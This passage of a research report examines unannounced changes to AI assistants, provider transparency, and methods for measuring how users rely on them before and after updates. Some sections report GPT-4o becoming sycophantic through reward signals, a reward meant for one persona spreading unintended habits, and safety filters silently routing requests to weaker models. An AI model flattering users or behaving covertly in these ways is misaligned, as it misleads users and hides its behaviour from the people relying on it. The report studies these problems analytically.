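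The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that told Claude to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

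The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. They did not affect developers using the same models through the API. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from ordinary feedback. It published its account in late April, about seven weeks after the first change.

### Filters that switch the model

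A filter can also change which model answers. In February 2026, OpenAI used automated monitors to look for suspicious cybersecurity activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for cyber* that these measures might affect developers doing legitimate security work. On February 12, a programmer wrote in the Hacker News forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that the tool had become slower and felt different that afternoon. The programmer switched on its logs and found that GPT-5.2, an older model, had answered.

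The log is good evidence of the substitution, but the programmer was guessing that the security checks had caused it. The guess is plausible because *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a statement that the checks were rerouting some users and that the company planned to add notifications. The rerouting evidently started before the notifications were ready.

In the most recent of these cases, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against certain requests about developing advanced language models, and deliberately gave users no sign when they took effect. On June 11, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguards visible (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Flagged requests would go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users would see this every time. WinBuzzer (2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong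 trade-off".

Anthropic kept the safeguard secret because people can probe a visible one to learn what triggers it, so a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust enough for release. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly and released sooner. This argument has some force for people trying to get around the filter, but the secrecy also misled users whose legitimate requests were flagged. They would have taken the altered answer as a fair sample of what Fable 5 could do.

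Anthropic's later practice is more open. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users see a notice whenever a request falls back to another model. Developers can get the same information from an automatic fallback that labels the response, described in Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. But users have to read the documentation to learn that the rules behind these switches have changed. For example, Anthropic updated the biology filter on August 6, 2026, according to one of its help pages, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names Opus 5 as the model that receives flagged biology requests, which previously went to Opus 4.8.

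### Why a provider may not know what changed

Anthropic could have told users what was happening with Fable 5, but in several of the other cases the provider did not know what it had changed, so it could not have written an accurate notice at the time.

One reason is how companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, other software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from several *reward signals*, which might measure correctness, safety or how much users liked the answer. Training reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers have in common, including features that nobody meant to encourage.

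The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company described this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of each change.

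OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger side effect in more detail. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI noticed but was not alarmed. Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

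The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy character, but as the words became more common in that character during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the character. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs as examples for later training, which strengthened the habit.

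OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and mentioned goblins even more often. The company resorted to instructing its coding agent, Codex, not to talk about such creatures. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction became public in a file on the code-sharing site GitHub before OpenAI had explained it.

Mentions of goblins do little harm and are easy to count once someone thinks to do so. The same process could presumably alter something less conspicuous, such as how often a model expresses uncertainty, or whether a contract summary gives the date the contract was signed or the date it takes effect. OpenAI's account doesn't show that this has happened, but it does show that a reward meant for a small part of a product can change the rest, and that one of the largest AI companies took several months to find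 the connection.

Testing before release catches only the side effects that the tests cover. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its release process had no test for sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked the update, as people might well like a model that flatters them. A few expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers, a decision it later called wrong. In the Claude Code episode, a narrow set of tests missed the harm from the new instruction. Tests also missed a bug that affected only resumed sessions, because they didn't resume a session under the conditions that triggered it.

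A developer who looks only at an average score can also miss a decline on one type of task. Chishti and colleagues gave several Claude models 25 programming prompts and scored three types of task separately. Scores for SQL and authentication code were stable from one model to the next, but scores for tasks that required structured data in a strict format varied much more. The trial was small, with three to five runs of each prompt, and they graded much of it by hand.

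They also report that Sonnet 4 passed every test on one database function one day and failed one of them the next, which they take as a hint of an unannounced change. With so few runs, the failure could just as easily have been chance.

A provider's tests may not match a user's needs, even when nothing goes wrong. The provider can measure whether a new version does better on thousands of standard problems, but it has no reason to know that one law firm's routine assumes the assistant gets payment terms right but is unreliable on dates.

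### What the Silent Updates Scorecard found

The incidents came to light one at a time, but Abraham and Bucknall compared providers systematically by scoring what each one publishes about changes to its models. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API and seven hosts, which run models made by others. It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the link between a model and its safety tests, plus four more that apply only to hosts.

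The nine providers averaged 16.4 points, which is 44.4% of the maximum of 37. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. Cohere's percentage score was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek had 15 points each, AI21 had 12, and Meta had 8.

One person scored the providers, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The co-author did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree, and a difference of a point or two between companies means little. The scores reflect only what an outsider could see in the first half of 2026. A zero means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public disclosure, though the company may keep careful records that it doesn't publish. Meta's score is especially uncertain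 because its API was partly closed to the public during the study.

The individual counts are more informative than the totals.

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that developers can choose | 5 of 9 |
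| Describes behavior changes in particular versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Points out safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Includes chatbot updates in the developer changelog | 1 of 7 |
| Names the snapshot that runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders match a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

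Abraham and Bucknall give the count for behavior changes as both "four of nine" and "3/9" in the same sentence. On either figure, more than half of the providers fall short. Changelogs record new models and new prices much more reliably than changes to models already in use, which existing users need to know about in order to adjust.

Developers can miss changes even when the changelog is thorough. DeepSeek documented ten releases under the name `deepseek-chat` over nineteen months, but the name in developers' software never changed, so nothing prompted them to check the changelog.

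The hosts' scores varied less. Six of the seven met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. They were weakest at describing how they had altered a model to run it. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it served each model, which can affect the answers. For instance, Together AI and Groq both offer OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI's customers can look up its precision. Since one company publishes this, the others probably could too but choose not to.

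### The missing link between the evaluation and the model in use

Providers test new models for safety and publish the results in reports that they often call *system cards*. Abraham and Bucknall could not confirm for any of the nine providers that the report describes the model now answering requests, though a reader would naturally assume it does.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gave detailed safety scores for models it called `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. OpenAI's API offered dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI did not identify in the card which snapshot had produced the scores, so an auditor with access to both the card and the API could not match the scores to a snapshot.

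Anthropic came closest, with a system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name in the API. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Even when the name returned with an answer matches, an outsider can't verify that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it are the ones the provider tested, because the provider supplies the name.

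The host Replicate offers a partial solution by labeling each deployment with a *content hash*, a code computed from the deployment's files that changes whenever the files do. An evaluator who records the hash can later check that the host is still serving the same files. No other company in the sample offered an equivalent.

Closing this gap would help the paralegal only indirectly, because a safety evaluation does not measure how often a contract summary gets a date wrong. It would matter more to regulators and to firms that choose an assistant based on published tests. They cannot tell whether the results still hold if the provider changes the system prompt or a filter a month after the evaluation.

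Outsiders could check for unannounced changes by running their own tests at regular intervals, but six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as doing so. Cohere, which scored well for openness, prohibits it explicitly. The other five forbid using the service to develop competing products, in language broad enough that it might cover comparing models. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

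## How can reliance be measured before and after a change?

To find out whether users have adjusted to a change in an assistant, researchers have to compare what those users accept and reject before and after it. Repeated tests of the assistant can show that it has changed, but they don't measure how users respond.

The simplest measure is the *agreement fraction*, the share of cases in which a user's final decision matches the AI's output. For a user who either accepts an answer or redoes the work, this is roughly the acceptance rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how appropriately people rely on AI advice, eight of which reported agreement. Researchers can calculate it without knowing which of the AI's answers were right, which makes it convenient but misleading after an update.

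### Why acceptance can fall when the user has learned nothing

Imagine a user who does 100 tasks with an assistant that gets 90 right. The user accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and redoes the rest correctly. On average, the user accepts 85.5 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so the acceptance rate is 89.5% and the finished work contains 4 errors.

After an unannounced change, the assistant gets only 75 of 100 tasks right. The user still accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, but overall acceptance falls to 81.25% because more of the answers are wrong. The number of wrong answers the user accepts rises from 4 to 10. A researcher who saw only the overall acceptance rate might wrongly conclude that the user had noticed the decline and become more careful.

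The new errors may also be harder to spot. If the wrong answers now look so plausible that the user accepts 80% of them, or 20 out of 25, the acceptance rate is higher than before the assistant got worse.

| Average over 100 tasks | Before | After, same acceptance rates | After, plausible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the AI | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| Right answers accepted | 85.5 | 71.25 | 71.25 |
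| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Overall acceptance | 89.5% | 81.25% | 91.25% |
| Correct results in the finished work | 96 | 90 | 80 |

Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *H* the share of right answers the user accepts, and *F* the share of wrong answers the user accepts. Then

*acceptance = pH + (1 − p)F*

*errors passed = (1 − p)F*

An update that makes the assistant less accurate lowers *p*, and acceptance can change for that reason alone. To tell whether the user is behaving differently, researchers need to know which answers were right and calculate *H* and *F* separately. *F* measures over-reliance, and 1 − *H* measures under-reliance. The accuracy of the user's final decisions, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported, can't replace *H* and *F* because it can change even when the user's behavior doesn't. In the example, it drops from 96% to 90% for this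 reason.

Estimating *F*, the rate at which a user accepts wrong answers, takes a lot of data when the assistant is usually right. If the assistant gives 10 wrong answers in 100 tasks and a user accepts 4 of them, the user's true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Researchers have to combine results from many users or plant extra errors.

### Spotting errors and leaning toward acceptance

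A user who becomes more willing to accept everything will have a higher *H* and a higher *F*, without being any better or worse at spotting errors. *Signal detection theory* separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the general leaning to accept. It assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of being correct, that right answers tend to give a stronger impression, and that the user accepts any answer whose impression is above a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas:

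*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.95) is about 1.64. The *sensitivity*, *d′*, is zero when the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and grows as the user gets better at telling them apart. The *criterion*, *c*, is positive for a user reluctant to accept answers and negative for one inclined to accept them.

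Before the change, the user in the example has a *d′* of 1.90 and a *c* of −0.70. Both stay the same when the assistant's accuracy falls to 75%, as they should, because the user's behavior has not changed.

With the plausible errors, *d′* drops to 0.80 and *c* to −1.24. The user still accepts 95% of right answers, so the lower *c* does not show that they have become more trusting. It falls because the wrong answers now look more like right ones, which moves the midpoint from which the theory measures *c*. Researchers should therefore report *H* and *F* alongside *d′* and *c*.

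### What a first answer adds

Agreement with an AI is not always reliance on it, because the user might have given the same answer alone. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer first, then show the AI's advice and let the person revise. This makes it possible to calculate the *switch fraction*:

*switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the AI's*

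Srinivasan and Thomason used this measure in their study of doctors, and calculated over-reliance and under-reliance from the same cases of initial disagreement.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves toward the advice. This is the *weight of advice*:

*weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)*

If a paralegal expects a contract review to take 10 hours, the assistant estimates 20, and the paralegal settles on 15, the weight of advice is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the user's first estimate.

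Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, measured the weight of advice in experiments with 1,511 people. Participants predicted whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. Some went past the AI's prediction, giving a weight above 1, and others moved away from it, giving a weight below 0. Telling people the real outcomes increased the weight they gave to the advice but improved their predictions only modestly.

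Ahn and colleagues point out that scores for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice combine the user's behavior with the AI's accuracy. The weight of advice doesn't combine the two, which makes it useful when accuracy may have changed. But it doesn't show whether users should have followed the advice, so researchers still need to calculate the weight separately for right and wrong advice.

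Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that take correctness into account:

*relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice*

*relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice*

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

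Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. For one group, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its judgment. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% without these explanations and 38.87% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.87% without explanations and 69.45% with them, which was not a significant difference.

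The high self-reliance seems to come mostly from people keeping their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret it as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. When people without explanations disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a *d′*, the signal detection measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, of only about 0.04. With explanations, *d′* was about 0.23, which is still low.

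Asking participants for their own answer before they see the assistant's may change the behavior that researchers want to measure, because someone who has already worked out an answer is probably better able to notice an error. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this two-step method, but it differs from ordinary use, where a paralegal, for example, doesn't summarize a contract before asking an assistant to do it.

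One alternative is to collect the unaided answers in a separate session, as *Interacting with fallible AI* did. Another is to compare people who see the advice with people who don't, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for some of its data. For example, suppose 40% of people without advice call a review fake, and 70% do so after an AI correctly calls it fake. The advice raised the share by 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 0.5. Comparing groups doesn't interrupt people's work, but it can't show how much any one person relied on the AI.

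### How much misplaced reliance costs

Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance count mistakes but not what they cost. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always makes the choice with the best expected payoff. Their method uses four scores:

- *B* is what the real user earns.
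- *R* is what the ideal decision-maker earns by choosing case by case whether to follow the AI.
- *Rₘ* is what the ideal decision-maker earns when required to follow the AI as often as the real user does, but free to pick the best cases.
- *R₀* is the better result of two fixed policies, always following the AI and always following the human.

Guo and colleagues then divide the user's shortfall into two parts:

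*reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)*

*discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)*

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

A simplified version of this calculation for the 100 tasks assumes that the ideal user can recognize every error. It can use the payoffs from the assembly-line game with Marvin, where accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and redoing the task earns nothing.

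Before the change, the real user earns 85.5 × 4 − 4 × 16 = 278 cents, and the ideal user earns 90 × 4 = 360. An ideal user who had to accept 89.5 answers would accept only right ones and earn 358. The real user therefore loses 2 cents by accepting slightly too few answers, and 80 cents by accepting 4 wrong answers in place of right ones.

When the assistant's accuracy falls to 75% and the user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the real user earns 125 cents and the ideal user earns 300. An ideal user who had to accept 81.25 answers, as many as the real user accepts, would include 6.25 wrong ones and earn 200. The real user now loses 100 cents by accepting too many answers and 75 by misjudging which ones to accept. The fall in total acceptance that looked like adaptation was much too small, since only 75 answers were correct.

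The formulas express these losses as shares of what case-by-case judgment could add to the better fixed policy, which can make comparisons over time misleading. Before the change, the better fixed policy is to accept everything, which earns 200 cents, and judgment could add 160. Afterward, the better policy is to redo everything, which earns nothing, and judgment could add 300. Discrimination loss therefore falls from 50% to 25%, although the user is no better at spotting errors. A study of updates should also report the losses in their original units.

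Separating the two losses can change what researchers recommend. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's advice. The participants accepted the advice too often, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on. Helping them recognize its errors would probably have done more good than making them generally more skeptical.

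The method requires a first answer for each case, the correct answer, an agreed payoff, and enough data to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could have inferred from the available information. That estimate is difficult when every case is a different text, so Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds. After an unannounced change, researchers would have to repeat the estimate, because the earlier data came from the earlier system.

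### Why questionnaires can give a different answer

Asking people how much they trust an assistant is easier than measuring what they do, but their answers can differ from their behavior. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, relative AI reliance was about nine percentage points higher with explanations than without them, while average trust was nearly the same (4.40 out of 7 with explanations and 4.45 without).

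Reliance depends on more than trust. For example, a paralegal might skip checks when forty contracts are due by evening. Besides time pressure, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists the risk of the decision and the person's ability to do the task by hand.

A general rating can also hide a change in what people trust the assistant to do. If the assistant's summaries become reliable on dates but not on payment terms, a paralegal might rate it 5 out of 7 both before and after the change, despite now checking entirely different parts of each summary.

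Even repeated ratings may miss changes in what people think. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found in *The Belief Update Gate* that 67.3% of reported beliefs about an AI's accuracy stayed the same from one trial to the next, but the underlying beliefs may have changed even when the reports did not.

Trust ratings alone can't show whether users' trust is well calibrated, because they don't measure how well the system performs. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports this limit in its questionnaire, which measured only whether users judged their trust to be well matched to the system. After an unannounced change, users might sincerely report that their trust is well calibrated because they are thinking of the earlier version.

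Questionnaires are still useful for finding out whether people noticed a change and how they explained it. Researchers shouldn't substitute them for observing reliance, especially since "trust" can refer to both what people report and what they do. Ahn and colleagues, for instance, call the weight of advice a measure of "behavioral trust".

### Measuring reliance in conversation

Most of these measures were designed for tasks with one right answer, where a person either accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis found little work on how to measure appropriate reliance on generative AI, whose output often has no single correct version.

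Researchers classify the same event in different ways. For example, if a person's first answer, the AI's advice, and the person's final answer are all wrong, the traditional approach is to call this over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. Under a third approach, based on whether technology dominates the user's decisions, it is "detrimental reliance". Two studies that report over-reliance may therefore be counting different events.

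In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain why reliance is harder to measure in conversation. A user may exchange many messages with an assistant, so there is no single moment when they accept its advice. They may keep one sentence of a reply and reject the next, or adopt its general approach while doubting its facts. Requests for personal advice may have no correct answer.

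One proposed measure is *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. A small distance between the assistant's draft and the finished document suggests that the user kept most of the draft. Relying on this measure alone to judge how people respond to an update would be risky. If a new version writes longer summaries, a paralegal may cut half the words and still trust every fact that remains.

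Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest measuring outcomes, such as whether users achieved their goals. This suits tasks without a correct answer, but the quality of the outcome doesn't always match the quality of the advice. The outcome may also take weeks to become clear, and the assistant could change again in the meantime.

Some researchers make a conversation easier to score by asking participants the same question before and after it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers could measure whether a person adopted the adviser's answer and how much their confidence changed.

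For longer pieces of work, researchers can plant errors and count how many remain in the finished work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use an assistant that gave plausible false information. In one task, participants summarized a scientific article with help from an assistant that had 11 errors built into its instructions. In another, they planned a trip to Copenhagen with an assistant that could offer 20 pieces of false information. The over-reliance score for each task was the number of errors in the finished work divided by the number planted.

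A person can get a low score without catching the errors, simply by writing a very short summary or never asking about a particular museum. A study of updates would do better to divide each person's score by the number of errors they actually saw.

Liu and colleagues also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. In the trip-planning task, people with high over-reliance scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low scores did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. This link is partly expected, since pasting more of the assistant's text carries over more of its errors. But researchers could still use such logs to see whether people start checking more after an update, without interrupting them to ask.

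### Designing a study of unannounced changes

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers usually measure reliance in one-off interactions and have seldom studied how it develops when a system's performance changes. A single session with an assistant of constant reliability can show how people learn to use it, but not whether they recalibrate when it changes. Changing the assistant mid-session would help, but it would test a habit only minutes old, whereas the paralegal's took months to form.

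A better study would first have everyone use the same assistant on realistic work until the rates at which they accept right and wrong answers level off. The researchers would then change the assistant themselves at a chosen time, because outsiders may not know when a provider's own update happens, and the update may reach different users on different days.

The study would need at least three groups, with participants assigned at random. One would continue with the unchanged assistant, one would get the changed assistant without being told, and one would get it with a notice. The group with the unchanged assistant is necessary because people's reliance may shift through practice, boredom or fatigue. Researchers can allow for this by subtracting that group's shift from the shift in each of the others:

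*effect on F = (F after − F before, changed assistant) − (F after − F before, unchanged assistant)*

They would do the same for *H*. They would also need to test, perhaps with a separate panel of readers, whether the new errors are harder to spot than the old ones. If they are, *F* could rise even if people check as carefully as before.

Comparing users who get a notice with users who don't would help explain a failure to adjust. If only the notified users adjust, the missing information is probably part of the problem. If neither group adjusts, either knowing about the change is not enough or the notice was not useful. Researchers could test this further by telling some users only that the assistant has changed and telling others what now works differently.

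The researchers would also have to decide whether to tell participants which answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people who received this feedback followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. A study that gives immediate feedback could therefore make users seem far better at adjusting their reliance than they would be at work.

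Finally, the researchers would have to score the tasks on which the assistant improved separately from those on which it got worse. Suppose half of a paralegal's decisions concern dates and half concern payment terms, and the paralegal accepts 10% of the assistant's dates and 90% of its payment terms. An update then makes the dates reliable and the payment terms unreliable. A paralegal who adapts fully might accept 90% of the dates and 10% of the payment terms, while one who never notices continues as before. Both accept 50% of the assistant's answers overall.

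## Can users tell that an assistant has changed?

The most direct test of this question used face recognition instead of a chatbot. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people recruited online to match portraits of American Civil War soldiers with other photographs of the same person. In each of eight trials, a participant saw a portrait and a ranked list of similar faces. The list came from one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021. The model was chosen at random for each trial, and nothing on the screen identified it.

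In a benchmark by Mohanty and colleagues, the new model found 76% of the correct matches and the old one found 54%. The new model also returned fewer faces, averaging about 20 per portrait compared with 378. From the second trial on, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous trial. To help them, the screen showed the waiting time, the number of results and the participant's own accuracy rating for both trials.

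Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 56.98% of the time when it had changed and 38.38% of the time when it had not.

Mohanty and colleagues describe participants as better at identifying a change than at noticing that nothing had changed. Signal detection theory suggests a simpler reading, that participants tended to answer "changed" whether or not it was true. The hit rate is 0.57, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, so

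*d′ = z(0.57) − z(0.62) ≈ −0.12*

*c = −½ [z(0.57) + z(0.62)] ≈ −0.24*

The negative criterion reflects participants' tendency to answer "changed". The sensitivity is also negative, but it is too close to zero for the sign to mean much. Even if all the comparisons were independent, its margin of error would run from about −0.24 to 0. The three percentages also imply that the model had changed in about 56% of comparisons, so a participant who always answered "changed" would have been right more often than the group.

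These figures pool everyone's answers, so they could hide a few people who were good at the task. Each person made only seven comparisons, which is too few to identify those people reliably.

### What participants went by

Participants' judgments depended mainly on how accurate each model had seemed. The larger the gap between their two accuracy ratings, the more likely they were to say that the model had changed. (One passage in the paper's methods interprets this coefficient the opposite way, but the findings and conclusion are consistent.) Waiting time and the number of results made no significant difference to their judgments. Ignoring waiting time was reasonable, because the researchers had added artificial delays. But the number of results, which was shown on the screen, was probably the best clue available.

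Participants' accuracy ratings were a poor guide to whether the model had changed because they depended on the portrait as well as the model. Each face that a participant judged to be a match raised the rating by about 24 points on a scale from −100 to 100, so a portrait with no obvious match could make an unchanged model look worse. Similarly, an unchanged assistant can seem better to a paralegal when a batch of simple contracts follows a batch of messy ones.

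Participants did give the new model a higher average rating than the old one, 33.62 versus 18.32, without knowing which was which. Their impressions partly reflected quality, but not well enough to reveal when the model had changed.

The better model also helped them slightly. Participants picked out 62.64% of the true matches in the new model's results, compared with 56.05% in the old model's. Their precision, the share of the matches they chose that were correct, stayed at about 81%. With the new model they scrolled through about 12 fewer results and finished about 17 seconds sooner. Believing that the model had changed had almost no effect on behavior, except that participants scrolled through about two more results. Users can therefore work differently after an update without being aware of the update.

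It is hard to say whether users of an AI assistant would do better or worse than these participants. The participants knew the model might change and had to consider the possibility after every trial, whereas a paralegal using an assistant may never think of it. But the participants had only a few minutes with each model, and a list of faces, unlike an assistant's replies, has no tone of voice that could reveal a change.

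### Users who knew there was a new model

For their second study, Mohanty and colleagues recruited ten active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying historical photographs. In April 2023 the site had added the new model alongside the old one, with a button to switch between them. Participants knew which model was which but not how they differed, so the change was unexplained. Over two weeks, each participant investigated ten photographs with both models and kept a diary.

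Participants preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both for the other 19. They disagreed about how the models worked. One thought the new model focused on the eyes and the shape of the nose, another on facial hair, and a third on hairstyle. One participant came to suspect that the new model also read words written on the photographs. Some felt that the old model was slower, although the two took the same time to return results. It may have seemed slower because there was much more to scroll through.

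Ten enthusiasts can't show how common such theories are. But they reached conflicting conclusions even though they had experience with the old model, clear labels and both versions side by side. A paralegal who learns only that an assistant has been "improved" has less evidence to judge by, because the old version is usually no longer available.

### How many answers a careful user would have to check

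More experience with an assistant should make changes easier to detect, but detecting a modest change in accuracy takes a surprising amount of it. Suppose the paralegal's assistant used to get 95% of summaries right and an update lowers this to 90%. The paralegal will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the drop. If *p₀* is the old accuracy and *p₁* the new one, the usual approximation for the number of summaries to check is

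*n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²*

The constants are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives about 150 checked summaries. A paralegal who checks one summary in ten would need 1,500 summaries to reach that number. At ten summaries a day, that would take about seven months of work, and the provider may well have changed the assistant again by then.

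Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the paralegal knows the old accuracy exactly. If the paralegal had to estimate that from checked summaries too, they would need to check about 340 from each version. The formula also assumes that the paralegal checks whole summaries chosen at random. In the running example, the paralegal checks only dates, so checking more of them would not reveal that the assistant has started to get payment terms wrong.

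Large changes are much easier to detect. If accuracy fell from 95% to 75%, checking about 15 summaries would be enough. Users are therefore most likely to miss moderate changes and changes confined to parts of the work they have learned not to check.

### Why changes in manner are easier to notice

Users can see the tone, length and formatting of every answer without checking anything. If an assistant goes from opening one answer in ten with a compliment to opening nine in ten that way, the chance of three such openings in a row rises from 0.1% to 73%. A user who sees three in a row could reasonably suspect a change within minutes.

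The best-documented case is Replika, an app that provides an AI companion. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the company behind it removed erotic role-play without alerting users. Companions that used to flirt back began changing the subject overnight. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about the app. Negative posts increased from about 23 a day to 141 and positive posts from 24 to 60, and the share of posts that were negative rose. That share had not increased at the same time the previous year, nor did it increase after another Replika update that June.

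Users clearly noticed this change, but a single rejected advance was enough to reveal it. A few more errors in every hundred answers would be much harder to detect. Forum posts also can't show how many users would have noticed on their own, because anyone who read the first complaints knew what to look for.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 changes across 19 platforms that people use for companionship. On Reddit, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes. But the sample can't show how often users notice changes, because Do and colleagues included a change only if it ended access to the companion or had already drawn a documented negative reaction.

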